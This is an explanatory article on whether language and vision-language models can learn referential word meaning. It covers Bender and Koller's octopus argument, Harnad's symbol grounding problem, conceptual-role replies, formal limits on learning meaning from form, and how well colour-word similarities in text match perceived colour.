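# Grounding word meaning in visual perception: can multimodal models learn what words refer to?

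## What is the difference between conventional and referential meaning?

Grounding, in linguistics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, is the connection of words, or of a machine's internal states, to something other than more words. The subject predates today's chatbots, but they have made it pressing. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns how words relate to one another from enormous quantities of text, and it can write fluently about fruit, cities and weather without having seen any of them. People, by contrast, learn many words with the thing in front of them. Text lacks referential meaning, which is the link between a word and the things in the world that it picks out. A growing number of models now train on images as well as text, and the images might be expected to add this link.

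Whether the hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what one means by "meaning", and researchers use the word in several senses, sometimes within one argument.

### One word taken apart

The word "coconut" has a form, which is the observable side of language. The form can be seven letters on a page, some bytes in a file, or a sequence of movements of the tongue and lips. In a signed language, the movements are mainly those of the hands and face. A typist who knew no English could copy the written form without a mistake.

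The word "coconut" is also related to other words. A coconut is a kind of fruit, it grows on a palm, and the word appears near "milk" and "husk". To know that eating a coconut implies eating a fruit, one has to know that coconuts are fruits, which is a fact about how the two words are related. A word's relational meaning is the part of its meaning that consists in its relations to other words. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses the term "inferential semantics" for nearly the same thing, the part of semantics that concerns relations between pieces of text.

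Some researchers think meaning depends mostly on relations of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the meaning of a concept lies in its role among other concepts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recount two of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". Everyone can use these terms sensibly, although neither clearly refers to anything in the world.

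The simplest account of how a word picks out things in the world is that its meaning is the set of those things. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) illustrates this with "dog", whose meaning would be the set of all dogs. Anyone who fully understands the word would apply it to all of them and to nothing else. But thousands of dogs are born and die every day, so the set keeps changing. Today's set probably shares no members with the set from thirty years ago, yet the word seems to mean what it meant then. Formal semanticists solve this by having "dog" pick out a set of animals for each time and each possible world. These include worlds that never come about, which on their account is how people can talk about what dogs would chase if there were no cats.

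That is precise, but nobody carries infinitely many sets of dogs in their head. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have therefore separated a word's reference from its sense, the way a speaker thinks of the thing. Many psychologists treat the sense as a kind of mental description (four legs, fur, barks), and Lake and Murphy point out that such a description lets a person find many of the world's dogs, though probably not all. So having a word's referential meaning is closer to being able to get from the word to the thing than to having the set. Someone who knows only which words go together would have no obvious way to pick out the coconut from a table holding a coconut, a mango and a cricket ball.

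Last is communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance on a given occasion. A cook who says "Coconut!" to a kitchen hand wants one passed over, while somebody who shouts it to a friend dozing under a palm wants the friend to move. The word and the fruit are the same in both cases. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, illustrate the difference between conventional meaning and intent with Ludwig Wittgenstein's builder, who calls out "Slab!" to his fellow workers. The utterance conventionally means a slab, but the builder wants somebody to bring him one.

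### Meaning as a relation

The definitions that much of the recent argument starts from are those of two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). Let $E$ be the set of expressions of a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents. Meaning is then a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

Here $E \times I$ is the set of all pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression and an intent, and $M$ contains only the pairs where $e$ can evoke $i$. $M$ is a relation and need not be a function, so one expression may evoke many intents, and many expressions may evoke the same intent.

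Conventional meaning, or standing meaning, is the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its contexts of use. With $S$ for the set of standing meanings, each language provides a relation

$$C \subseteq E \times S,$$

whose members are pairs $(e, s)$ of an expression and a standing meaning. English has one such relation and Thai another. Bender and Koller decline to say exactly what an $s$ is, because linguists have competing theories and the argument does not need a winner. They do insist on one property. A standing meaning must have an interpretation, for example some means of testing it for truth against a model of the world. They also admit to an idealisation: $C$ drifts over time, and no two speakers share it completely.

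On this account, to understand an expression is to retrieve $i$ given $e$. A speaker with intent $i$ chooses an expression $e$ that $C$ pairs with a standing meaning $s$ suited to that intent in the situation. The listener reconstructs $s$ from $e$, then uses what they know about the situation and the speaker's state of mind to try to work out $i$. This last step can require a lot of inference. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The conventional meaning of "Napoleon" identifies a French emperor, but the listener has to infer that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat. Whether understanding consists only of retrieving intents is disputed; *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) rejects the account, which it calls "understanding-as-mapping".

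For example, suppose a teacher in a hot classroom says "Open the window!" to a pupil sitting beside the only window.

The form of "Open the window!" is sixteen characters, counting spaces and the exclamation mark, or about a second of sound. Its relational meaning includes the facts that "open" is the opposite of "close", that "window" belongs with "pane" and "curtain", and that the sentence is built like "Shut the door!" A patient reader could work out much of this from other sentences.

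The conventional meaning is roughly an instruction to the hearer to get a certain window open, one that speaker and hearer can both identify. It is the same in a classroom, on a train and in a burning house, and it does not specify which window is meant. The word "window" refers to windows in general. The phrase "the window" is a referring expression, a phrase used to pick out a particular thing, which here is one sheet of glass in one wall. A pupil who knows English perfectly still has to look around, or remember the room, to find it.

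The teacher's communicative intent is to make the room cooler. In the burning house, someone saying the same words would intend to escape, so $M$ pairs this one expression $e$ with at least two values of $i$. The teacher might do just as well by saying "It's boiling in here", which has a quite different standing meaning. If the speaker were a technician on a support line, the window would be a rectangle on a screen. Bender and Koller allow for this, since communicative intents can concern abstract worlds such as file systems and bank accounts. The standing meaning also changes in that case, because "window" has more than one in English, so neither $M$ nor $C$ is a function.

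The benefit of understanding shows when something goes wrong. If a painter has sealed the window shut, a pupil who has recovered only $s$ will push at it, fail and sit down again, while one who has also recovered $i$ may think of opening the door.

### Two uses of "conventional meaning"

Conventional and referential meaning are therefore not opposites, and treating them as opposites causes a good deal of confusion. Cheng and Cotterell separate the contrast between reference and sense from the contrast between what an utterance means by convention and what a speaker means by it in context. Reference can be either conventional or particular to an occasion. English speakers use "window" by convention to refer to windows, but a speaker in a classroom one afternoon may use "the window" to refer to a particular sheet of glass. When the question is what a machine can learn from text, the useful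 contrast is between referential and relational meaning.

For Bender and Koller, conventional meaning already involves the world outside language, because a standing meaning must have an interpretation. They therefore argue that a system trained purely on form has too little to go on to learn either $M$ or $C$, and illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. They grant that the internal states of such systems reflect similarities between words, but consider this only a weak reflection of meaning. They also don't count the relation between sentences and a deeper grammatical structure, such as a graph of which word depends on which, as meaning. A system could perhaps learn such graphs from form alone, but they would still leave out what people use language for.

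But "conventional meaning" is also used in nearly the opposite sense, for the dictionary-like knowledge that a model does get from text, such as that a coconut is a fruit and a bachelor is unmarried. Referential meaning is then whatever images or bodily experience add. This usage is understandable, since the relations between words are also a matter of convention. However, it means two people can agree on every fact about a text-trained model and still disagree about whether it has learned conventional meaning. "Relational meaning" is a safer name for what text provides, and it leaves "conventional meaning" free for Bender and Koller's sense.

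Søgaard suspects a similar misunderstanding in a related dispute. Some writers hold that language models have syntax but no semantics at all, while others hold that they have inferential semantics without reference. Søgaard thinks the two camps largely agree, and that much of their disagreement depends on where each thinks syntax ends.

### The Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of why relational meaning, however much of it there is, might not add up to reference. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was writing about the symbolic programs that dominated artificial intelligence at the time. Such a program manipulates tokens according to explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A person can interpret the tokens as standing for horses or chess pieces, but that interpretation is the person's. The symbol grounding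 problem is how the interpretation could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad's illustration has two versions. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters you look up leads only to more strings, never to what they mean, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. This is difficult, though perhaps not hopeless. People have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes from little more than the texts, and Harnad explains that they could do this because they already knew a first language and knew about the world.

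Now suppose you have to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, with no other language to match it against and no experience to draw on. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that it is a much more accurate picture of what a purely symbolic program faces. A larger dictionary would not help, because every new entry consists of more characters.

Harnad's proposed solution is to tie a basic set of words to perception and define the others in terms of them. For example, telling two horses apart, or judging how alike they are, requires only something like a copy of the image each one casts on the retina. Calling an animal a horse, and not a mule or a donkey, also requires a detector for the features that horses share and that animals easily confused with them lack. Elementary words are names attached to the output of such detectors. Further words can then be defined by description,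 in the pattern "An X is a Y that is Z".

Not every word needs its own connection to perception. In a later blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) distinguishes direct grounding, the ability to recognise and handle a word's referents, from indirect grounding through other words. Harnad and colleagues had found that someone who has grounded around 1,000 words can learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. Someone who has never seen a coconut can learn the word from "the large, hard-shelled fruit of a palm", provided that "hard" and "fruit", or the words that define them, are directly grounded. On this view, whether a model can connect any of its words to the world matters more than what share of them it would need to connect to images.

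A present-day language model represents each word or piece of a word by an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, so the numbers for "coconut" are not arbitrary in the way that its letters are. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept this difference but think the puzzle remains, because an embedding may be systematically related to the embeddings of other words and still have no connection to any fruit.

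### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the difficulty is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which differ in the things they connect.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement within the same system | "Football" and the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick, the movement of kicking |
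| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Asking someone to repeat a garbled message |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s program that consulted a base of medical rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections |

Relational grounding is an odd item on the list because it connects words only to more words, which is the situation Harnad wanted to escape. It is included because people do use the term that way. Epistemic grounding can mislead for a different reason. A chatbot that looks up its answers in a database is grounded in this sense, and may give better answers as a result, but we can still ask what connects the database entries to the world.

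In this scheme, Bender and Koller's relation $M$, which links expressions to communicative intents, belongs to communicative grounding. It still depends on referential grounding. For example, two people may have linked "coconut" to different things, one to the smooth green fruit sold for drinking and the other to the brown hairy one, and they may need some conversation to discover the difference.

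The distinction between sensorimotor and referential grounding is the hardest to keep track of, and the most important for models that train on pictures. Sensorimotor grounding connects one representation to another inside a single system, such as the word "coconut" to a stored impression of how coconuts look, while referential grounding connects a representation to actual coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. In the 2023 post, Harnad agrees that the problem was always about referents, but holds that the capacity to recognise and handle things is what connects words to them directly. On this view, the two kinds of grounding, which the table lists in separate rows, are nearly the same connection.

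### Text-only and vision-language models

A text-only model is a language model trained only on text. In its basic form, it is a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" should assign a high probability to "be". After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the connections slightly to make the correct token more probable. Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Cheng and Cotterell count such rankings as a signal from outside language, so "text-only" describes a finished chatbot less accurately than the network it started from.

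A vision-language model trains on images together with text. It turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a single space, so that the embeddings of the word "coconut" and a photograph of one can lie close together. "Multimodal model" is a wider term that also covers models trained on sound or on the movements of robots. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "LLM", short for large language model, both for language-only systems and for models that also process images, depending on the context. A claim that "LLMs" lack reference may therefore apply to only one of these kinds.

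Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, describe combining language with other kinds of data as a potential solution to the symbol grounding problem. In the table's terms, a vision-language model most plainly has something like the perceptual half of sensorimotor grounding, which is a connection within the model between a word and how a thing looks.

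## Can the meaning of words be learned from text alone?

Images can add referential meaning to a language model only if text has not already supplied it. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as text, cannot learn any meaning, referential or otherwise. But in a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

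### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, whether a communicative intent (the relation $M$) or a standing meaning (the relation $C$).
2. The training data of a language model consist only of form. Bender and Koller reserve the term "language model" for systems whose sole training task is predicting strings.
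3. Form alone does not give a learner enough of a signal to work out $M$ or $C$.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Most of the dispute is about whether form carries too little signal to learn meaning from. The learner sees the expression $e$ many times but never sees a pair $(e, i)$, so nothing in the data shows what the intent $i$ might be. On this view, more text would help no more than a larger dictionary would help Harnad's learner of Chinese. Memorising good replies would not be enough either, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and the learner would need to store infinitely many pairs of message and response.

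### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and type messages to each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

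This often works because A and B mostly exchange trivial news to pass the evenings, and replies to such messages only have to be friendly and coherent.

A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks how B's turned out. O cannot build one because he does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends that reply, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that the reply's meaning comes entirely from A. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A interprets O's sentence as if he did too.

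Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to explain how to make them into a weapon. A good answer requires some inventiveness and an accurate mapping between words and things, and O lacks the mapping. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point if A survived the bear. They also gave the plea to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the plea as a scene involving a survivalist, one of GPT-2's suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

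### Java without outputs, photographs without captions

A fluent English speaker who is bad at making weapons might do no better than O in the bear example, so the example doesn't test understanding of meaning alone. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases.

The first concerns the programming language Java. We can interpret a Java program $e$ as a function $i$ from inputs to outputs, so here too meaning is a set of pairs $(e, i)$. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Then somebody asks it to run a program and give the result.

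In the other case, a model trains on English text and on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs that are not connected to the text. It can be trained on the photographs with any task that involves only images. The tester then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, which the model should answer with a number. Or the tester says that Kim saw the picture and exclaimed "What a cute dog!" and asks what is cute, which the model should answer by picking out a region of the photograph.

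Bender and Koller freely call these tests "ridiculous", because nobody could expect the models to pass. What interests them is the reason, which is what the training data leave out. (A present-day chatbot that can tell you what a Java program prints is no counterexample, as it has also read manuals and forum posts that show the output.)

For multimodal models, the more important case is a system trained on text and photographs that are not paired with each other. It may have learned to tell dogs from wolves by sight, and it may have learned from text that dogs bark and chase cats. But without the pairing, nothing connects the word "dog" with the dogs in the pictures.

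A learner might be able to work out which words go with which pictures without being shown any pairs. Suppose that photographs of dogs look more like photographs of wolves than like photographs of lorries, and that the words "dog", "wolf" and "lorry" show the same pattern in text. With enough words and pictures, the learner could try to match the two patterns. Engineers have done something similar with languages, building programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence matched to its translation. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would reply that accurate translation does not require understanding.

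According to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Søgaard goes further and argues that even reference is probably learnable from raw text, because the higher-order statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and kinds of data. Whether reference can be learned this way depends on how much of the structure of perception text preserves, which researchers can measure.

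### Failing a test and lacking meaning

Bender and Koller make two distinct claims, which are easily confused. The first is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and the second is that such a system lacks meaning however it behaves. The philosopher John Searle's older Chinese Room argument depends only on the second. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books, and Searle grants that the answers might be as good as a Chinese speaker's. Bender and Koller doubt that training on form alone would ever enable a system to answer that well.

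The behavioural claim is hard to refute. Michael (2020) points out in the blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* that it only predicts that the system would fail some test, so a sceptic can respond to any success by asking for a harder one. But Bender and Koller also made a more specific prediction. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number, and they suggested that such sums were beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed almost at once. Michael recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael was less impressed by the bear advice, because guidance from national parks was almost certainly in the training text, whereas B would have had to improvise.

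More recent evidence comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, with undergraduates and paid online participants as judges. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a laid-back, introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang and rarely writes more than five words. With this persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% that guessing would give, and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5's rate was 36%. The rate for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%. The study appeared in PNAS in May 2026, and GPT-5 has also passed, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

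In one respect this test is harder than the octopus's, because the judges know that one of their partners is a machine and A suspects nothing. In other respects it is a good deal easier. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games, and small talk is what Bender and Koller thought O could manage. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. One detail does count against them, though. Asking about the weather looks like a fine way to expose a partner who has never been outdoors, yet it was among the least effective strategies. (It may have helped the models that their instructions included a city and the current time.)

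Five minutes is also a short test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, notes that these results come from strangers typing briefly to one another, and that judges with more experience detect the machine more often. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of experience across their two groups. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, with 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on tasks ranging from conversation to spotting objects in pictures. It shows that the systems are getting closer to people.

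The behavioural claim therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2020, although none of this evidence tests it directly. Jones and Bergen describe large language models as learning from feedback as well as from the statistics of text, and a system that learns from feedback is not a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

Sceptics can accept results like these without giving up their claim about meaning, perhaps too easily. Michael remembers a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, where someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would show if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. Her reply turned out to be a good one, because systems later scored above 90% while doing badly on other tests of understanding. But if sceptics give the same reply every time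 a system passes a test, no test result could change their minds.

### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill challenge the argument's starting definition of meaning. They object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing it. This is a little unfair, since $M$ links expressions to intents, but the octopus's problem with coconuts is certainly one of reference.

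Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but none of the features in the picture seems necessary. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You know what "postage stamp" means without ever having considered these possibilities, so the set of things it refers to cannot fix its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think its meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is its place in a web of other concepts. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

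They argue that text can reveal such roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements can reveal how gravity works because gravity produced them. A model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has already learned part of what "stamp" means. Whether it has learned enough of the role depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which can't be determined from the fact that it was trained on text.

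This is a strong reply to the claim that a text-only model has no meaning at all, but it gives much less support to the claim that such a model has referential meaning. Piantadosi and Hill agree that O lacks some parts of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, and compare him to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't pick it out by its chemistry. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others, but it is presumably important for "coconut".

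They do suggest that someone who has the right relationships between concepts can use them to determine what a word refers to. This is plausible for stamps. If you saw a stranger pay for a glass disc and stick it on a letter, you would probably call the disc a stamp. But you would first have to recognise the paying, the sticking and the letter, and O can't recognise any of them.

### A small foothold

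In reply to the octopus test, Michael suggests that O may need to recognise only a few things, because a small amount of grounding, combined with a great deal of text, might yield most of the rest.

Suppose O has read enough to place every colour word on three scales, from dark to light, from cool to warm and from washed-out to saturated. If each scale runs from 0 to 1, "lavender" might be at $(0.8, 0.3, 0.2)$ and "navy" at $(0.1, 0.1, 0.7)$. O still doesn't know what any of the scales measure, or even whether "light" refers to the light end or the dark end.

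O then follows the cable ashore and asks A to show him something light and something dark, something warm and something cool, something saturated and something washed-out. These six demonstrations show him both ends of all three scales. He can then pick lavender out of a heap of paint cards by looking for a colour that is quite light, fairly cool and rather washed-out, though nobody has shown him lavender. Six demonstrations would be enough whether English had twenty colour words or two thousand. Michael asks when O learned the meaning of "lavender", and finds it hard to accept any answer other than "partly underwater, and partly on land".

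Bender partly agreed. Michael quotes an online discussion during the conference in which Bender wrote that a learner with a toehold somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get "a long ways".

The example also shows that the absence of meaning from the data does not by itself make meaning impossible to learn. Statisticians often infer things that never appear in their data, such as the hidden states of a process when they see only its results. They may recover how the states are related and how often each follows another, and lack only the labels. O is in much the same position before he comes ashore.

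If Michael is right, Bender and Koller's claim weakens to something like the claim that some part of meaning, possibly a small part, has to come from outside text. This still matters, because without at least one demonstration O could have every scale reversed. It also fits Harnad's figure of about 1,000 directly grounded words, although that is a fairly large starting set. But Michael's example assumes that O has accurate positions for all the colour words. Real text may not provide them, because people tend to write down what is unusual, mentioning that a sheep is black but rarely that one is white.

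### Unit tests as a foothold

In the Java case, the text may already contain a starting point for learning meaning. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works as intended. A typical line, `assertEquals(f(x), 9)`, checks that the function `f` returns 9 when given `x`. GitHub contains many such lines. To predict what comes after `assertEquals(f(x),`, a model must, in effect, work out the value of `f(x)`.

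Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java this way, but they say the developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests, which they count as partial grounding. Michael doubts that the developer would have to do anything special. The word `assertEquals` is easy to spot by its form, and filling in the value after it is next-token prediction. Other clues are less obvious. For example, programmers nearly always look up items in a list using numbers within the list's length, which gives some information about the values of those numbers at that point.

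Michael also cautions that programmers have habits in which cases they choose to test. If those habits are systematic, a learner may be unable to tell them apart from how Java works.

### What assertions can and cannot teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the question about unit tests into mathematics. They write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ for the value of an expression $e$ in a context $\kappa$, where the context is the text on either side of it. In a language of sums, the value of `2+6` is the number 8. The learner never sees values. It can only ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

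$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The oracle represents everything a learner could infer from assertions in text, assuming that people mostly assert what is true. English has assertions too. For example, a reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that the two descriptions refer to the same animal. The oracle provides far more information than real text, because the learner can query it about any pair of expressions.

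To emulate a language, the learner must turn every expression into a representation. It can query the oracle as many times as it needs, as long as it eventually stops. A second program then takes two representations and a context and, without consulting the oracle, must always correctly decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

Whether the meaning of words can be learned from text alone depends on how meaning varies with context. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums are strongly transparent, since `2+6` equals 8 wherever it appears. A programming language with variables is not, because `x` may be 2 in one program and 5 in another. English is not either, because "she" and "the window" refer to different things in different contexts.

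Strongly transparent languages can always be emulated by a simple method. The emulator goes through every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent `2+2`, it queries the oracle about each string until it finds one with the same value as `2+2`. The first match is `4`, so the position of `4` in the list becomes the representation of `2+2`. The sum `3+1` gets the same position, and `2+3` gets a different one. The search always ends because `2+2` is itself on the list.

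Even here, the learner has learned only that `2+2` and `3+1` go together, not that either has to do with four of anything. In the terms of the previous section, it has relational meaning. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system cannot have meaning if meaning consists in identifying things in the world, but they ask whether it could at least emulate meaning.

When values vary with context, emulation can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a function `leq()` returns whether $n < M$. Each language fixes $M$ at some whole number or infinity, and its programs state $n$ but never $M$. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` well enough for the second program to tell, for any $n$, whether they have the same value.

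Suppose that $M$ is infinite. Then the oracle returns yes for every $n$ the learner tries. The learner must eventually stop querying, and suppose the largest $n$ it has tried by then is 1,000. If $M$ had been 1,001, every answer would have been the same, so the learner would have produced the same representations. But the two languages differ at $n = 1{,}001$, because 1,001 is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. The second program receives identical representations and an identical context in both cases, so it returns the same answer for both languages and is wrong about one of them. A learner that tried every number up to a billion would fail in the same way at a billion and one. No program can therefore emulate the whole family of languages, which is what it means for emulation to be uncomputable.

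The proof is sound, but its bearing on English is less clear. It concerns a family of languages built for the purpose, and many other languages in which meaning varies with context may be learnable. The impossibility also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If $n$ could not exceed a million, about twenty questions would be enough to find $M$, since each question can halve the remaining range. The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes, although people who understand English often make them.

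It is also unclear whether the obstacle has anything to do with text. Someone who ran the programs would see `True` for every $n$ they tried, which is exactly what the oracle reveals, and they would still need to look at $M$ itself to know what it is.

In other ways, the model makes learning from text look easier than it is. In it, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" has to refer to the same dog whatever the situation outside the text. Merrill and colleagues expect that adding the outside world would make the learner's task harder, though they prove nothing about natural languages. They also consider text by many authors with different beliefs, where the oracle returns true if two expressions are equal according to any one author. Then even infinitely many assertions may not be enough to determine which expressions are equivalent.

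### What grounding data would have to contain

Bender and Koller concede that a system can conceivably learn meaning when form is paired with grounding data of some kind, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. Their examples are text with photographs, and dialogues with a record of where people were looking or whether each exchange succeeded. They also stress interaction, because small children learn words best from someone who is attending to the same thing they are.

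The condition about intent is easy to overlook when the grounding data are captioned photographs. A photograph of a window with the caption "an open window" gives a learner something to connect the word "window" with, which the unlabelled photographs did not. But it contains very little about why anybody would mention a window. A photograph of the hot classroom, captioned with the teacher's "Open the window!", would show the window and perhaps a few red faces. A video in which the pupil opens the window and the teacher stops fanning the air with an exercise book would show much more of what the teacher wanted.

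## How much of the visible world can be recovered from text?

Text alone contains a good deal of information about how things look. People write that limes are green, that turquoise is close to teal and that a zebra resembles a striped horse. A model trained on enough of this text might learn similarities between colour words that largely match the similarities sighted people see between the colours. Text would then convey which things look alike, and by how much, but not what any of them looks like.

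### Six hues on a circle

Suppose red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta lie evenly spaced on a circle, in that order. If the circle has a radius of 1, neighbouring hues are 1 apart, hues two steps apart are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. A learner has learned from text these distances between the six words. It can also see the six hues and judge how far apart they look, but nobody has told it which word names which hue.

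There are 720 ways to pair six words with six hues, but only 12 fit the distances. The learner can rotate the circle of words to any of six positions, or flip it over and rotate it to six more. All 12 pairings fit the distances equally well, including the correct one and one in which "red" names yellow, "yellow" names green, and so on round the circle.

Now somebody points to the red hue and says "red". This leaves two pairings, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps "yellow" with "magenta" and "green" with "blue". Naming yellow as well rules out the mirror image. Naming cyan instead would not, because cyan is directly opposite red and has the same position in both pairings.

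In general, $d + 1$ points in general position fix a distance-preserving map in $d$ dimensions. "General position" means that the points do not all fit into a flat space of fewer dimensions, so three points in a plane must not lie on one line, and four points in ordinary space must not lie in one plane. Call the hues that somebody has named for the learner anchors, and let $a_0, \dots, a_d$ be their perceived positions. The learner wants the position $x$ of some further colour word, and knows from text that it lies at distance $r_i$ from each anchor $a_i$. Squaring these distances and subtracting the equation for $a_0$ from the others leaves

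$$2(a_i - a_0)\cdot x = \|a_i\|^2 - \|a_0\|^2 + r_0^2 - r_i^2, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d.$$

These $d$ linear equations for the $d$ coordinates of $x$ have exactly one solution if the anchors are in general position. The hue circle needed only two anchors, rather than the three a plane usually requires, because the centre of one circle must map to the centre of the other and so acts as a third.

Colours vary in three dimensions, which can be described as lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, so four anchors would be enough if text gave the distances between colours exactly. Fewer might be enough because real colours are unevenly arranged. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If red is moved slightly towards yellow on the circle, only one of the 720 pairings fits, and the learner needs no anchors. But it always needs the second circle, because a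 learner that perceives no colours has nothing to match the distances to.

### Eighteen colour words

Text would have to supply roughly the right distances, and researchers can check whether it does. In an early test, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models with colours as people see them. They used a dataset in which 51 speakers of American English each gave one-word names to 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they found the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances correspond to how different two colours look. For the models, they put each colour word into 366 plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the word's embeddings.

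Abdou and colleagues then made two tables, one of the similarity between every pair of words and one of the similarity between every pair of colours, and checked whether the tables ranked the pairs alike, a method called representational similarity analysis. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, so, leaving ties aside, the rankings agreed on 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

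So the two tables resemble each other only loosely. The broad groups were right. In both tables, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. But the order within such groups didn't match consistently.

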